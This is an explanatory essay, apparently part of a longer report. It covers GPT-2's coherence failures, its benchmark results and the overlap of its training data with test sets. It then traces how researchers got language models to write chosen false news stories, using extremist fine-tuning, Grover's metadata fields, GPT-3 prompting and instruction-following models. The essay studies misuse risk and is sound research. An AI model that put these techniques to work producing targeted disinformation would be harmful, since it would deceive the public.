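Each token GPT-2 generates becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest, and it can't go back and delete one, so a single bad choice can change the direction of a story. Suppose, for illustration, that every token has the same small chance of making the text permanently incoherent. If that chance is 0.5%, about 8% of 500-token texts stay coherent (0.995 to the power 500). If it is 0.1%, about 61% do. Lowering the chance from 0.5% to 0.1% would therefore produce more than seven times as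 many usable articles, even though the improvement would be hard to notice in a single sentence.

Some real errors do no harm, and a model can return to its subject after a detour. In the technical paper, Radford and colleagues describe giving GPT-2 the opening of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText. When the program always chose the most probable token, the model recited the speech. When the program drew from the full list of tokens, the text usually departed from the original within 100 to 200 tokens, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 0.5% to 1% per token. The text still kept a similar style after that and didn't turn into nonsense.

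### The unicorn article and GPT-2's usual failures

The unicorn article contains several contradictions. The unicorns first have a "distinctive horn" and then four horns each. They are new to science, yet their discovery solves a mystery almost two centuries old. They may descend from "a lost race of people", which becomes "a lost alien race" two paragraphs later. A reader who skims may miss all of this, because each sentence follows naturally from the one before and Pérez's name appears in each of the last seven paragraphs.

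Radford and colleagues disclose that they picked the article from ten attempts, so it is a poor guide to typical output. Even if each attempt had only a 10% chance of being this good, a batch of ten would contain at least one such article 65% of the time. OpenAI considered the hand-picked samples in its announcement "not too unrepresentative". It also estimated that about half the attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, but it did not define "reasonable" or give the number of trials, so the estimate is best taken as the impression of people who had used the model a lot.

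The unselected samples in the technical paper contain errors and sudden changes of subject. Given a passage about soldiers in the American Civil War, the smallest model had a man born in New York go "home to England". It then produced the marker that ends a document and started a Reuters report on Syria. In training, only this marker separates one WebText document from the next, so some of GPT-2's sudden changes of subject are probably the start of a new document. The full model stayed with the Civil War but had a captain born in 1829 "during the Revolution", which ended in 1783, and later had him promoted to second lieutenant, a lower rank.

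GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, which is a similar kind of mistake. It had learned which words tend to go together, and a description of a fire can be fluent in any setting. It was also unreliable with details from the prompt. When it summarised news articles, it confused details such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. Anyone using GPT-2 to write a false story that depends on one specific detail would need to check that the detail was right.

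Repetition came mostly from how words were sampled, and more training data did little to reduce it. See and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 repeated itself almost as much as the Fusion Model when both sampled from the same number (k) of most likely words, even though GPT-2's training set was 45 times larger. When the models sampled from all possible words, both repeated words about as often as people do.

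### Which failures persist in 2026

Models still get stuck in loops, especially when they reason at length before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics contest in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37%. A higher temperature mostly stops the loops, and most providers recommend one, but Pipis and colleagues consider this a stopgap because the answers are still longer than necessary. Several ordinary chat models in their tests hardly looped, and these are the better comparison for writing articles.

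Researchers still disagree about why language models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training text with those based on copying circuits in the trained model. The same induction heads that keep a name consistent could also make the model repeat a phrase. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence for this, along with a separate kind of repetition that appears early in training and involves no dedicated circuit. The usual remedies have side effects. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty on repeated words changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

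Contradictions have become much rarer. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, about ten times what GPT-2's context could hold, and had another model search them for contradictions. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, or roughly one in every ten stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.52 and the weakest system 3.7. The search will have missed some, but newer models have since overtaken all the models tested. The errors mostly concerned factual details and the order of events, and their number grew roughly in proportion to the story's length. *ConWriter* (2026) also reports that strong models still lose consistency in long stories.

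Li and colleagues' list of 19 types of error does not include switching to another subject, presumably because that failure has become too rare to count. The listed error closest to a fire under water is a breach of the story's own setting, such as an iPhone in Victorian London, and GPT-5 made about three errors of that general kind per ten million words. News articles are also far shorter than these stories. If GPT-5's overall error rate held for 500-word articles, about one in 180 would contain a contradiction, whereas the best of ten GPT-2 samples contained several.

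## How GPT-2 compared with models trained on one kind of text

OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-2 predicted text better than earlier models came from standard tests. Researchers had long compared language models on a few shared datasets, most of which are split into a training portion and a test portion. The models with the best scores had generally been trained on the same kind of text as the test. Radford and colleagues scored GPT-2 on the test portions without first showing it any of the training portions, which OpenAI calls the zero-shot setting.

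Someone who wants to generate fake news with a specialist model first has to collect many news articles and train the model on them. With a general model such as GPT-2, a headline and a dateline may be enough to generate a fake article.

### Results on eight datasets

Four of the eight datasets are Wikipedia text, which OpenAI had removed from WebText. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 contain whole articles. On enwik8 and text8, the model predicts characters instead of words. Enwik8 keeps Wikipedia's page markup and some text in other languages, while text8 has only lowercase letters and spaces. Two more, Penn Treebank and One Billion Word, are news text.

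The last two check whether a model uses context. In the Children's Book Test, the model picks a missing word from ten options. In LAMBADA, it predicts the final word of a passage, which people can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens of context.

| Test | Earlier record | Small | Medium | Large | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
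| WikiText-2, perplexity | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 59.23% | 45.99% | 55.48% | 60.12% | 63.24% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 85.7% | 87.65% | 92.35% | 93.45% | 93.30% |
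| Children's Book Test, names | 82.3% | 83.4% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 89.05% |
| enwik8, bits per character | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| text8, bits per character | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

Bits per character is the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each character. Raising 2 to the power of that average gives the perplexity per character, so lower is better for both measures.

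The full GPT-2 beat the earlier record on every dataset except One Billion Word. The smallest version beat the records on WikiText-2 and the Children's Book Test but not those on Penn Treebank or either character dataset. Only the full model beat the record on WikiText-103.

### Where GPT-2 gained and where it lost

The size of GPT-2's lead over models trained on one kind of text depended heavily on how much text those models were trained on. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) gives the sizes of the first three training portions below.

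| Dataset | Words in the training portion | Full GPT-2's perplexity against the record |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million | 23% lower |
| WikiText-2 | 2 million | 53% lower |
| WikiText-103 | 100 million | 4% lower |
| One Billion Word | 800 million | 93% higher |

The two WikiText datasets are especially useful for this comparison because they share the same test articles. The best specialist model trained on WikiText-2, which has 2 million words, scored 39.14 (lower is better). The best one trained on WikiText-103, which has about 50 times as many words, scored 18.3. GPT-2 scored about 18 on both. The two specialists also differed in design, but GPT-2's large lead on WikiText-2 is probably due more to how little text the specialist was trained on than to GPT-2's own ability. Still, a propagandist would often have similarly little text to train a specialist on, for example about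 a scandal that broke the day before.

GPT-2 also made large gains on tests of how well a model uses context. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was less than a tenth of the previous record. On the Children's Book Test, it closed most of the gap to human readers, who score 96% on common nouns and 92% on names. These results are consistent with the later finding that its attention heads can copy a name from hundreds of tokens back.

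GPT-2's ability to use context across sentences was useless on One Billion Word, because the dataset consists of news sentences in random order. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), who built the dataset, warn in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* that it can't test this ability. They also report scores for earlier methods, where lower is better. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words scored 67.6, better than the smallest GPT-2. Their best combination of 2013 methods scored 43.8, only slightly worse than the full GPT-2.

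Radford and colleagues attribute GPT-2's result on One Billion Word to the shuffling of its sentences and the size of its training portion, the largest of the eight. The age of the text may also have contributed. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained three models of the same size on web pages collected in 2013, 2016 and 2020. Models trained on later pages were worse at predicting the One Billion Word sentences, which come from a 2011 news collection. WebText's links run to the end of 2017. Radford and colleagues ran no experiment to separate these explanations.

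GPT-2's one loss was on a dataset of news sentences in random order, so that loss is weak evidence that GPT-2 models ordinary news articles poorly. GPT-2 set a record on Penn Treebank, which also consists of news.

### How the test procedure affected the scores

Some of GPT-2's records depended on how Radford and colleagues ran the tests. Unlike web pages, the older datasets put spaces before punctuation, split contractions in two and replace rare words with a placeholder, which occurs only 26 times in WebText's 40 billion bytes. Radford and colleagues wrote programs, called de-tokenizers, that undo as much of this as possible. The programs are reversible, so the resulting probabilities still apply to the original text.

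De-tokenizers, programs that undo the odd formatting in the test datasets, improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. GPT-2 beat the WikiText-103 record by only 0.82 points, so it would have missed that record without them. Its margins on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, about 11 and 21 points, are too large for formatting to explain. The adjustment seems fair, since the specialized models had learned the formatting in training and GPT-2 had not trained on the datasets. But someone had to look at each dataset to write the program, and Radford and colleagues call de-tokenizing a simple form of domain adaptation.

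The treatment of rare words also seems to matter. The smallest GPT-2 scored 29.41 on WikiText-2 and 37.50 on WikiText-103, although both use the same test articles. WikiText-2 replaces many more rare words with the placeholder because its vocabulary has 33,000 words, compared with 270,000 for WikiText-103.

Scores also depend on how much earlier text the model can use for each prediction. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at once, so a tester has to cut a longer text into pieces, and the first words of each piece have almost no context. Overlapping the pieces avoids this but takes more computing. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports both methods for the second-largest GPT-2 on WikiText-2. The model scored 19.44 with separate pieces and 16.44 with pieces that overlapped by half.

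Hugging Face notes that 19.44 is close to the 19.93 in the original paper, which might suggest that OpenAI split the text into separate pieces and so understated its model's performance. The match may be partly luck, because Hugging Face's code averages over GPT-2's tokens, while Radford and colleagues averaged over words. Either way, changing the window moved the score by three points, more than three times the margin on WikiText-103.

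GPT-2 beat the record on LAMBADA only with the help of a word filter. Without the filter, it got 52.66% of the final words right, below the record of 59.23%. Most of its wrong answers continued the sentence sensibly but couldn't end it. After "He gave the keys to", for example, "the" is a good prediction, but the test requires a last word, such as "Anna". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, points out that an ordinary language model is given no indication of this requirement. Radford and colleagues added a filter that banned common words such as "the", and accuracy rose to 63.24%.

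The earlier record holder also had help, because its developers limited it to words that appeared in the passage. That rule would have hurt GPT-2, since 19% of the correct answers don't appear there. Without help, the best earlier language model got 19% right. GPT-2 therefore did better both with and without help, but the published scores, 63.24% for GPT-2 and 59.23% for the earlier record holder, come from models that had different kinds of help.

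### Variety or size?

OpenAI presented these results as a success for varied training text, but GPT-2 was also much larger than most of its rivals. Transformer-XL, the record holder on WikiText-103, had 257 million parameters according to *GNN-LM* (2021), a sixth as many as the full GPT-2. Its design keeps a memory of the text before its current window. The medium GPT-2 had somewhat more parameters than Transformer-XL, but its perplexity was 26.37, worse than Transformer-XL's 18.3. On One Billion Word, the record holder had about 800 million parameters and about half the perplexity of the GPT-2 model closest to it in size.

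Results were closer on the character datasets, where the medium GPT-2 narrowly beat a slightly smaller Transformer-XL on text8 and narrowly lost to it on enwik8. Overall, though, a model trained on enough text of one kind predicted that kind better than a general model of similar size. For example, Grover, which was trained only on news, predicted news over 5 perplexity points better than GPT-2 models of equal size.

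GPT-2's WikiText-103 record lasted about two months. In April 2019, *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) reported a score of 16.4 with Transformer-XL. Their program updated the model's parameters after it predicted each stretch of the test text, so the model adapted to the article's names and style. This technique is legitimate because the model never learned from words it had yet to predict, but GPT-2 was tested without it. In June, *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019) reported 17.4 for another model built on Transformer-XL, which did not use the technique. GPT-2 kept its lead on text8, where Krause and colleagues reached 1.04, and narrowly on enwik8, where they reached 0.94.

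Larger general models then far outperformed those trained on one kind of text. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 170 GB of text, that reached a perplexity of 10.7 on WikiText-103. It also cautions that such large training collections may include the test articles.

### Had GPT-2 already seen the answers?

The same suspicion applies to GPT-2. OpenAI had removed Wikipedia's pages from WebText, but other websites copy and quote Wikipedia, and WebText could contain other test texts too. Radford and colleagues checked by looking for 8-grams, sequences of eight consecutive words, that occur in both a test portion and WebText. They stored WebText's 8-grams in Bloom filters, compact tables that can produce false matches but never miss real ones, and kept the false-match rate below one in 100 million.

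On average, 3.2% of the 8-grams in a test set also occurred in WebText, while 5.9% occurred in that test set's own training set.

| Test portion | Overlap with its own training portion | Overlap with WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| One Billion Word | 13.19% | 3.75% |
| enwik8 | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 | 2.34% | 3.94% |

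The specialist models' training data usually contained more of the test text than GPT-2's did, except on the WikiText-2 and text8 datasets. In WikiText-103, for example, one of the 60 test articles was also in the training portion.

Many of the matches are common phrases. Overlap had a small effect where Radford and colleagues could measure it. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. One book in the test portion of the Children's Book Test, *The Jungle Book*, was in WebText, so they reported scores on a different portion. The method misses paraphrases, so it would not count a page that retells a test article in other words.

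GPT-2's developers also checked how much of the model's own writing overlapped with WebText, its training data. When GPT-2 continued articles it had not seen, most of its continuations shared less than 1% of their eight-word sequences (8-grams) with WebText, compared with a median of 2.6% for real articles. GPT-2's articles were therefore mostly new text, and a search for copied passages would not have exposed them.

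The overlap problem grew with later models. OpenAI dropped the Wikipedia datasets and One Billion Word when it tested GPT-3, because too much of them was in the training data. It kept Penn Treebank, where GPT-3 scored 20.5.

### Tasks other than prediction

OpenAI's boldest claim was that a model trained only to predict text would learn other skills. GPT-2 did best on the pronoun puzzles that Trinh and Le had used, solving 70.7%, while the previous record was 63.7%. The test has only 273 puzzles, so the 7-point lead is about 19 puzzles. People solve more than 92% of them. The task also suits language models unusually well because they don't have to write anything.

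GPT-2 trailed the best specialised systems when it had to write the answer itself. CoQA tests reading comprehension through a series of questions about a passage. Its F1 score measures how well the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. GPT-2 scored 55, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions with answers. People score 89, and the best specialised system came close to that. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

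GPT-2 did far worse without a passage to read. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it answered 4.1% correctly, while systems that could look up documents managed 30% to 50%. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question, which was right 1% of the time. However, the full model got 63.1% right on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. Radford, who said he had thought he was good at trivia, got 14 out of 100 right under the same conditions.

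Summarising news articles is the task closest to journalism, and GPT-2 did it poorly. On ROUGE, which measures overlap with summaries written by people, GPT-2 averaged 21.4, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. The first three sentences scored 31.6, close to the best specialised system's 32.8, because reporters put the main facts at the top. GPT-2 tended to focus on the end of the article, which it processed last and which is usually the least important part. Its translations were also weak, as expected of a model trained on only 10 MB of French.

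Radford and colleagues conceded that GPT-2's performance on such tasks was far from usable in practice. The failures turned out to depend largely on size. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and no specialised training either:

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | GPT-3, examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| CoQA, F1 | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
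| Natural Questions, correct | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |

GPT-2's prompts for Natural Questions and translation also contained a few examples, so for those two the last column is the fairer comparison.

### General and specialised models in 2025 and 2026

General models now often match or beat specialist models on the specialists' own subjects. *ELBench* (2026) tested nine models on education. Two were specialists, made by further training a large general model, and neither ranked first in either part of the test. General models had caught up with them within months through routine updates. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on medicine understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it.

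The counterexamples also come from medicine. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), a medium-sized medical model averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did best on classification and fell behind on open-ended tasks such as planning treatment. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American physicians rated a specialised clinical tool above three leading general models for accuracy and usefulness. They also rated it better sourced, so its advantage may come from the documents it draws on as much as from its training. The paper notes that another recent study found the opposite.

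In experiments that control the training data, specialised models mostly do better. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, trained models with a billion parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned them on a small specialised collection. The models predicted the specialised text better if that collection had also made up 1% to 5% of their training text from the start. Their error was 2.0% lower for music notation, 1.5% lower for mathematical proofs and 0.8% lower for chemistry. On proofs, such a model beat one three times its size that had been trained on the proofs only in fine-tuning. The benefit was generally larger for material less like ordinary web text, but it could disappear with very small collections because the model was trained on the same texts too many times.

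Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. They sorted web pages into 16 groups, trained one general model, then copied it and trained each copy further on a single group. With a large computing budget, an ordinary general model needed up to 50 times as much data to match the copies.

These findings are fairly consistent. Given the same size and data, a specialist model usually predicts text on its own subject better than a general one, as Transformer-XL did on WikiText-103. Commercial general models still outperform specialists because they are larger and improve quickly. *ELBench* adds that the advantage of specialisation lasts longest where a program can easily check the answers, as in mathematics or code.

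News lacks both features that favour a specialised model, since it is plentiful on the web and no simple automatic check can establish whether readers will believe an article. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, predicts that specialised pretraining will help little in analysing political news, because such text is similar to the text general models were trained on. The prediction is about sorting and labelling articles, and the paper's own experiments concern reports of armed conflict. But the reasoning probably applies to writing articles too, so a producer of false news in 2026 has little reason to build another specialised model like Grover.

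### What better prediction means for writing news

Perplexity is still used to measure progress, but it covers only part of what a modern model can do. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured the loss figures it published in November 2026 on its own code, which is again a single kind of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that such figures leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much this matters for models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models.

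GPT-2 was not trained further after pretraining, as modern models usually are, so perplexity is a better guide to its abilities than to a modern model's. Without special training on news, GPT-2 could predict news text well and use context from much earlier in a passage. Both skills would help someone write a convincing false story.

Ngo and colleagues object to news datasets partly because perplexity does not measure whether text is true. They argue that testing models on news encourages developers to build models that imitate news style without regard for facts. That is a defect for most users, but it may not matter to someone producing propaganda.

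Perplexity is also a poor measure of control over content, which a propagandist would want. Suppose a false story of 500 tokens has to accuse a particular politician, and the model gives the token for that politician's name a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/2. The story would almost certainly accuse someone else, but a perplexity of 17.5 would rise to only about 17.7, because the average negative base-2 logarithm would rise by just 9/500, or 0.018.

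## Making a language model write a chosen false story

A propagandist usually starts with a claim, such as that a certain minister took a bribe, and needs an article that makes that claim. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, point out that people write fake news either for advertising revenue or to push an agenda, and that both goals require them to be selective about the story. GPT-2 was poorly suited to writing a chosen story because it followed the topic and style of a prompt but gave users no way to specify what the article should claim.

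GPT-2 treats a prompt as the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. Under a headline about the minister's bribe, it might describe the evidence, but it might also report the minister's denial or an inquiry that found nothing, because real articles under such headlines contain all of these. Adding an instruction to leave out the denial would not help much, since GPT-2 would treat the instruction as more text to continue.

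Suppose the story depends on four details and GPT-2 gets each one right 70% of the time. Only 24% of drafts would then have all four right. If half of all drafts are also too incoherent to use, as OpenAI's estimate for familiar subjects suggests, only about one draft in eight would be usable.

Giving GPT-2 a longer prompt makes it more likely to keep to the prompt's subject and style. Solaiman and colleagues call this "context forcing." Zellers and colleagues considered it a heavy-handed workaround, because the prompt may still fail to convey what the user wants and a person has to write the article's opening. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues still thought it was difficult to get a language model to produce convincing messages consistently without a lot of human oversight.

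### Fine-tuning on chosen texts

Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities, so the user no longer has to rely on the prompt alone to control the output. OpenAI's generator of Amazon reviews is the simplest example. Every Amazon review comes with a star rating and a product category, and a model can learn which wording goes with which label. Solaiman and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which Adelani and others fine-tuned even the smallest GPT-2 to write fake Amazon and Yelp reviews that people found convincing.

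Reviews are unusually easy to control, though, because the star rating and the product determine most of what a review needs to contain. News articles have no comparable labels, since nobody has sorted millions of them by, for example, which minister is accused of what.

Newhouse and colleagues, the Middlebury Institute researchers, tried to give GPT-2 a political position instead of a star rating. They compiled four collections of extremist writing and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each:

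- **White supremacist:** the manifestos of five right-wing terrorists.
- **Jihadist:** several years of speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, in English translation.
- **Marxist-Leninist:** works by Lenin, Mao and Gaddafi, and a treatise by Peru's Shining Path.
- **Anarchist:** 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine and a book.

Each copy then generated about 50 texts that began with the same phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. In the published examples, the Marxist-Leninist copy produced a warning about reactionary politics within the workers' movement, and the jihadist copy produced a call to support the caliphate. The anarchist copy was less successful. It produced something like an economics column about income inequality, with statistics and a claim that countries with left-wing governments tend to be more unequal.

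Newhouse and colleagues thought any "ideology score" would be imprecise, so they measured vocabulary instead. Their first measure, tf-idf, finds words that are common in one group of texts and rare in the others. In its simplest form, it multiplies a word's count by the logarithm of the number of groups divided by the number of groups that use the word. If "jihad" occurs 20 times in one copy's output and never in the other three, it scores 20 × log₂(4/1) = 40. "World", which all four copies use, scores 20 × log₂(4/4) = 0. The highest-scoring words for each copy matched its ideology, while those for the original GPT-2 covered a wide range of subjects.

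They also used two automated methods to sort the output into four topics, without labels showing which copy had produced each text. The first method gave clear clusters, but the second gave mixed results. One of the second method's topics was plainly Marxist-Leninist ("imperialism", "proletariat") and another was plainly jihadist, but a third consisted largely of ordinary words such as "say" and "time", and the fourth contained both "european" and "anarchist".

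Counting words can't show which side a text is on. One output of the white supremacist copy called for the destruction of Christianity, the opposite of its source's position, before returning to attacks on Islam. Newhouse and colleagues traced the passage to a manifesto whose author sets out common arguments against Christianity to refute them. The copy had apparently learned both sides of the debate, and it sometimes produced the side the author rejected. Neither measure would reliably catch this mistake, because an article attacking Christianity uses much the same vocabulary as one defending it.

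Newhouse and colleagues describe such lapses as few and conclude that fine-tuned models can write "substantively consistent text". That conclusion is reasonable if the user is an extremist who wants many comments with a certain outlook. Their findings are much weaker evidence about false news, because thousands of different claims can fit the same outlook. To make a model repeat one specific falsehood, a propagandist would need a collection of texts that already assert it, and no such texts exist for a newly invented scandal.

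### Grover's fields for each part of an article

Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, built a model that lets its user specify an article more directly. Their model, Grover, treats a news article as five fields: the domain (the website that publishes it), the date, the authors, the headline and the body. It learns their joint probability,

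p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

which means how likely the five are to occur together. The domain affects the style, since the same event reads differently in *The New York Times* and on a partisan site. The headline carries the claim.

A model trained only on fields in this order could write a body to fit a headline, but not a headline to fit a body. Training it on every possible order would solve this, but five fields have 120 orders. Zellers and colleagues instead randomly divided each article's fields into two sets during training, kept the standard order within each set, and had Grover predict the first set and then the second. Each field can go into either set, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. They also dropped each field 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that Grover learned to handle missing information.

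Every field has its own start and end markers. To generate a body, the software puts the known fields in order, adds the body's start marker, and samples tokens until Grover produces the end marker. Zellers and colleagues illustrate this with an anti-vaccine article for which the user supplies a domain, a date and a headline. Grover writes the body, then invents an author, and finally writes a new headline that suits the article better. GPT-2 could reliably do only the first of these steps, because its user could not ask for a particular part.

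### Grover's data, cost and scores

No suitable collection of news with metadata existed, so Zellers and colleagues made one, RealNews, from Common Crawl. They kept only the 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed and extracted the fields from each article. After they removed duplicates, the collection was 120 GB, three times the size of WebText. They used articles from the December 2016 to March 2019 crawls for training and kept articles from April 2019 for testing.

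Grover has the same design as GPT-2. Zellers and colleagues trained it in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which match the small, medium and full GPT-2. Training the largest, Grover-Mega, took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised AI chips and cost roughly $25,000 at $0.30 per core-hour. Gathering the data cost another $10,000. Zellers and colleagues concluded that real propagandists could easily afford this. That is true of a government, though any propagandist would also have needed people with the skill to do it.

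On the April 2019 articles, Grover's perplexity was more than 5 points lower than that of GPT-2 models of the same size. The comparison covers only the small and medium models because OpenAI had not yet released the larger ones. Zellers and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 did worse because WebText also contains pages other than news. Timing probably contributed too, since WebText's links end in December 2017 and Grover had trained on news from the month before the test.

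The effect of the metadata is more relevant to controlling what the model writes. Zellers and colleagues measured perplexity on only the article body, with and without the metadata as context. The metadata lowered it by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and Grover-Mega reached 8.7. Even a small drop can make a whole article much more probable, because perplexity is an average over all tokens and most words in an article hardly depend on its headline. A drop from 9.4 to 8.7, for example, saves log₂(9.4/8.7), or 0.11 bits per token, which is about 56 bits over 500 tokens. The true article is then about 2⁵⁶ times as probable with the metadata as without it. Much of that gain presumably comes from names and events that appear in the headline.

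A lower perplexity doesn't prove that Grover writes what its user asked for. Readers had rated Grover's rewritten propaganda as more trustworthy than the originals, possibly because Grover hadn't followed the propaganda headlines and had written something milder. To test this, Zellers and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 3, how well each article's body agreed with its headline, date and author. Human-written propaganda averaged 2.85 and Grover's averaged 2.64.

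Grover's articles therefore mostly kept to the subject, though less closely than those by human propagandists. The score may be somewhat too high, because Grover wrote the body of each propaganda article first and then rewrote the headline. If the raters saw the new headline, part of the agreement came from adjusting the claim to the article, whereas a propagandist wants to adjust the article to the claim.

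A headline also gives fairly coarse control over the story. It can state that a minister took a bribe, but it has no room for the amount, the witness and the date of the meeting, so Grover would invent these. Solaiman and colleagues mention another 2019 model with a different control, CTRL, from the software company Salesforce. Its users choose a "control code" for a kind of text, such as a news story or a review. Solaiman and colleagues judged that Grover wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but that GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse for other purposes.

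### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

In 2020, GPT-3 made much of this retraining unnecessary. A user could put a few examples of the desired text in the prompt, and the model would write more like them without any change to its parameters. The Middlebury researchers also tested GPT-3, and VentureBeat quotes their conclusion that producing ideologically consistent fake text was "as simple as prompting GPT-3". A year earlier, they had needed a collection of manifestos and a separate fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 for each ideology.

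The most detailed tests from this period are in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), by CSET, a research centre for security and technology at Georgetown University. OpenAI gave the researchers access to GPT-3 before it was publicly available, and they tried it on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Short messages on a set theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human work |
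| A medium-length story from a headline or similar prompt | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Rewriting a news article to support another view | Fairly good, in a small test |
| New material for conspiracy theories such as QAnon | Copied the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
| Divisive messages for particular groups | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Messages meant to change opinions on foreign policy | Changed some survey answers, after humans selected the messages |

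The second task is the closest to writing a false news story, and GPT-3 still benefited from fine-tuning on it. This fits the way small errors accumulate, since the model has fewer chances to stray in a short message than in an article. Fine-tuning had also become easy. In Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, Andrew Lohn of CSET said that a much smaller dataset and half an hour of training had turned GPT into "a New York Times writer". However, Lohn was describing a change of style, which does not determine what claims the text contains.

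CSET found that GPT-3 worked best when a person wrote the prompts and chose among the results. The researchers expected it to help people produce disinformation at a much larger scale, but not to replace all of them. They also found that GPT-3's stories lacked focus and tended towards extreme views, and argued that these faults matter less in disinformation than elsewhere. That is plausible for angry posts on social media, but less so for a fake news report, where a loss of focus can obscure the accusation. CSET called its results a low-end estimate, because real propagandists might have more money and fewer scruples. But skilled researchers wrote the prompts and picked the best output in several tests, so the success was partly due to them.

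### Models that follow instructions

GPT-3 still continued text, so its user had to find a prompt whose natural continuation was the desired article. Developers then began fine-tuning models on requests paired with suitable responses, which trained them to respond to "write an article claiming that…" by writing the article. The user can list the name, the amount and the witness in ordinary sentences and ask for a correction if one is missing, which neither GPT-2's prompt nor Grover's headline allowed.

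In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues compared 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. They wrote 2,200 requests for material about British politics, half on false voting rules and half on invented stories about members of parliament. The requests covered four stages of a campaign: the opening of a news article, a fake social media account, a post about the news and a reply to the post. Another model sorted the responses into those that complied, refused, softened the message or were incoherent.

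The five oldest models, which include GPT-2, produced 83.5% of the softened or incoherent responses. Williams and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 already fine-tuned to follow instructions, but this training alone evidently wasn't enough to make a small, old model useful. The newer models generally followed the request. But the news task required only two sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model keeps to a falsehood through a whole article.

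Researchers now routinely generate false stories to order for other experiments. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of whether language models believe misinformation, used four models to write misleading accounts of specified events in elections, health, finance, education and public services. A judging step then filtered the accounts, whereas with GPT-2 a person had to read the drafts and throw out the failures. All four were older models. Two were 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other two were downloadable models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba.

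### How often models refuse

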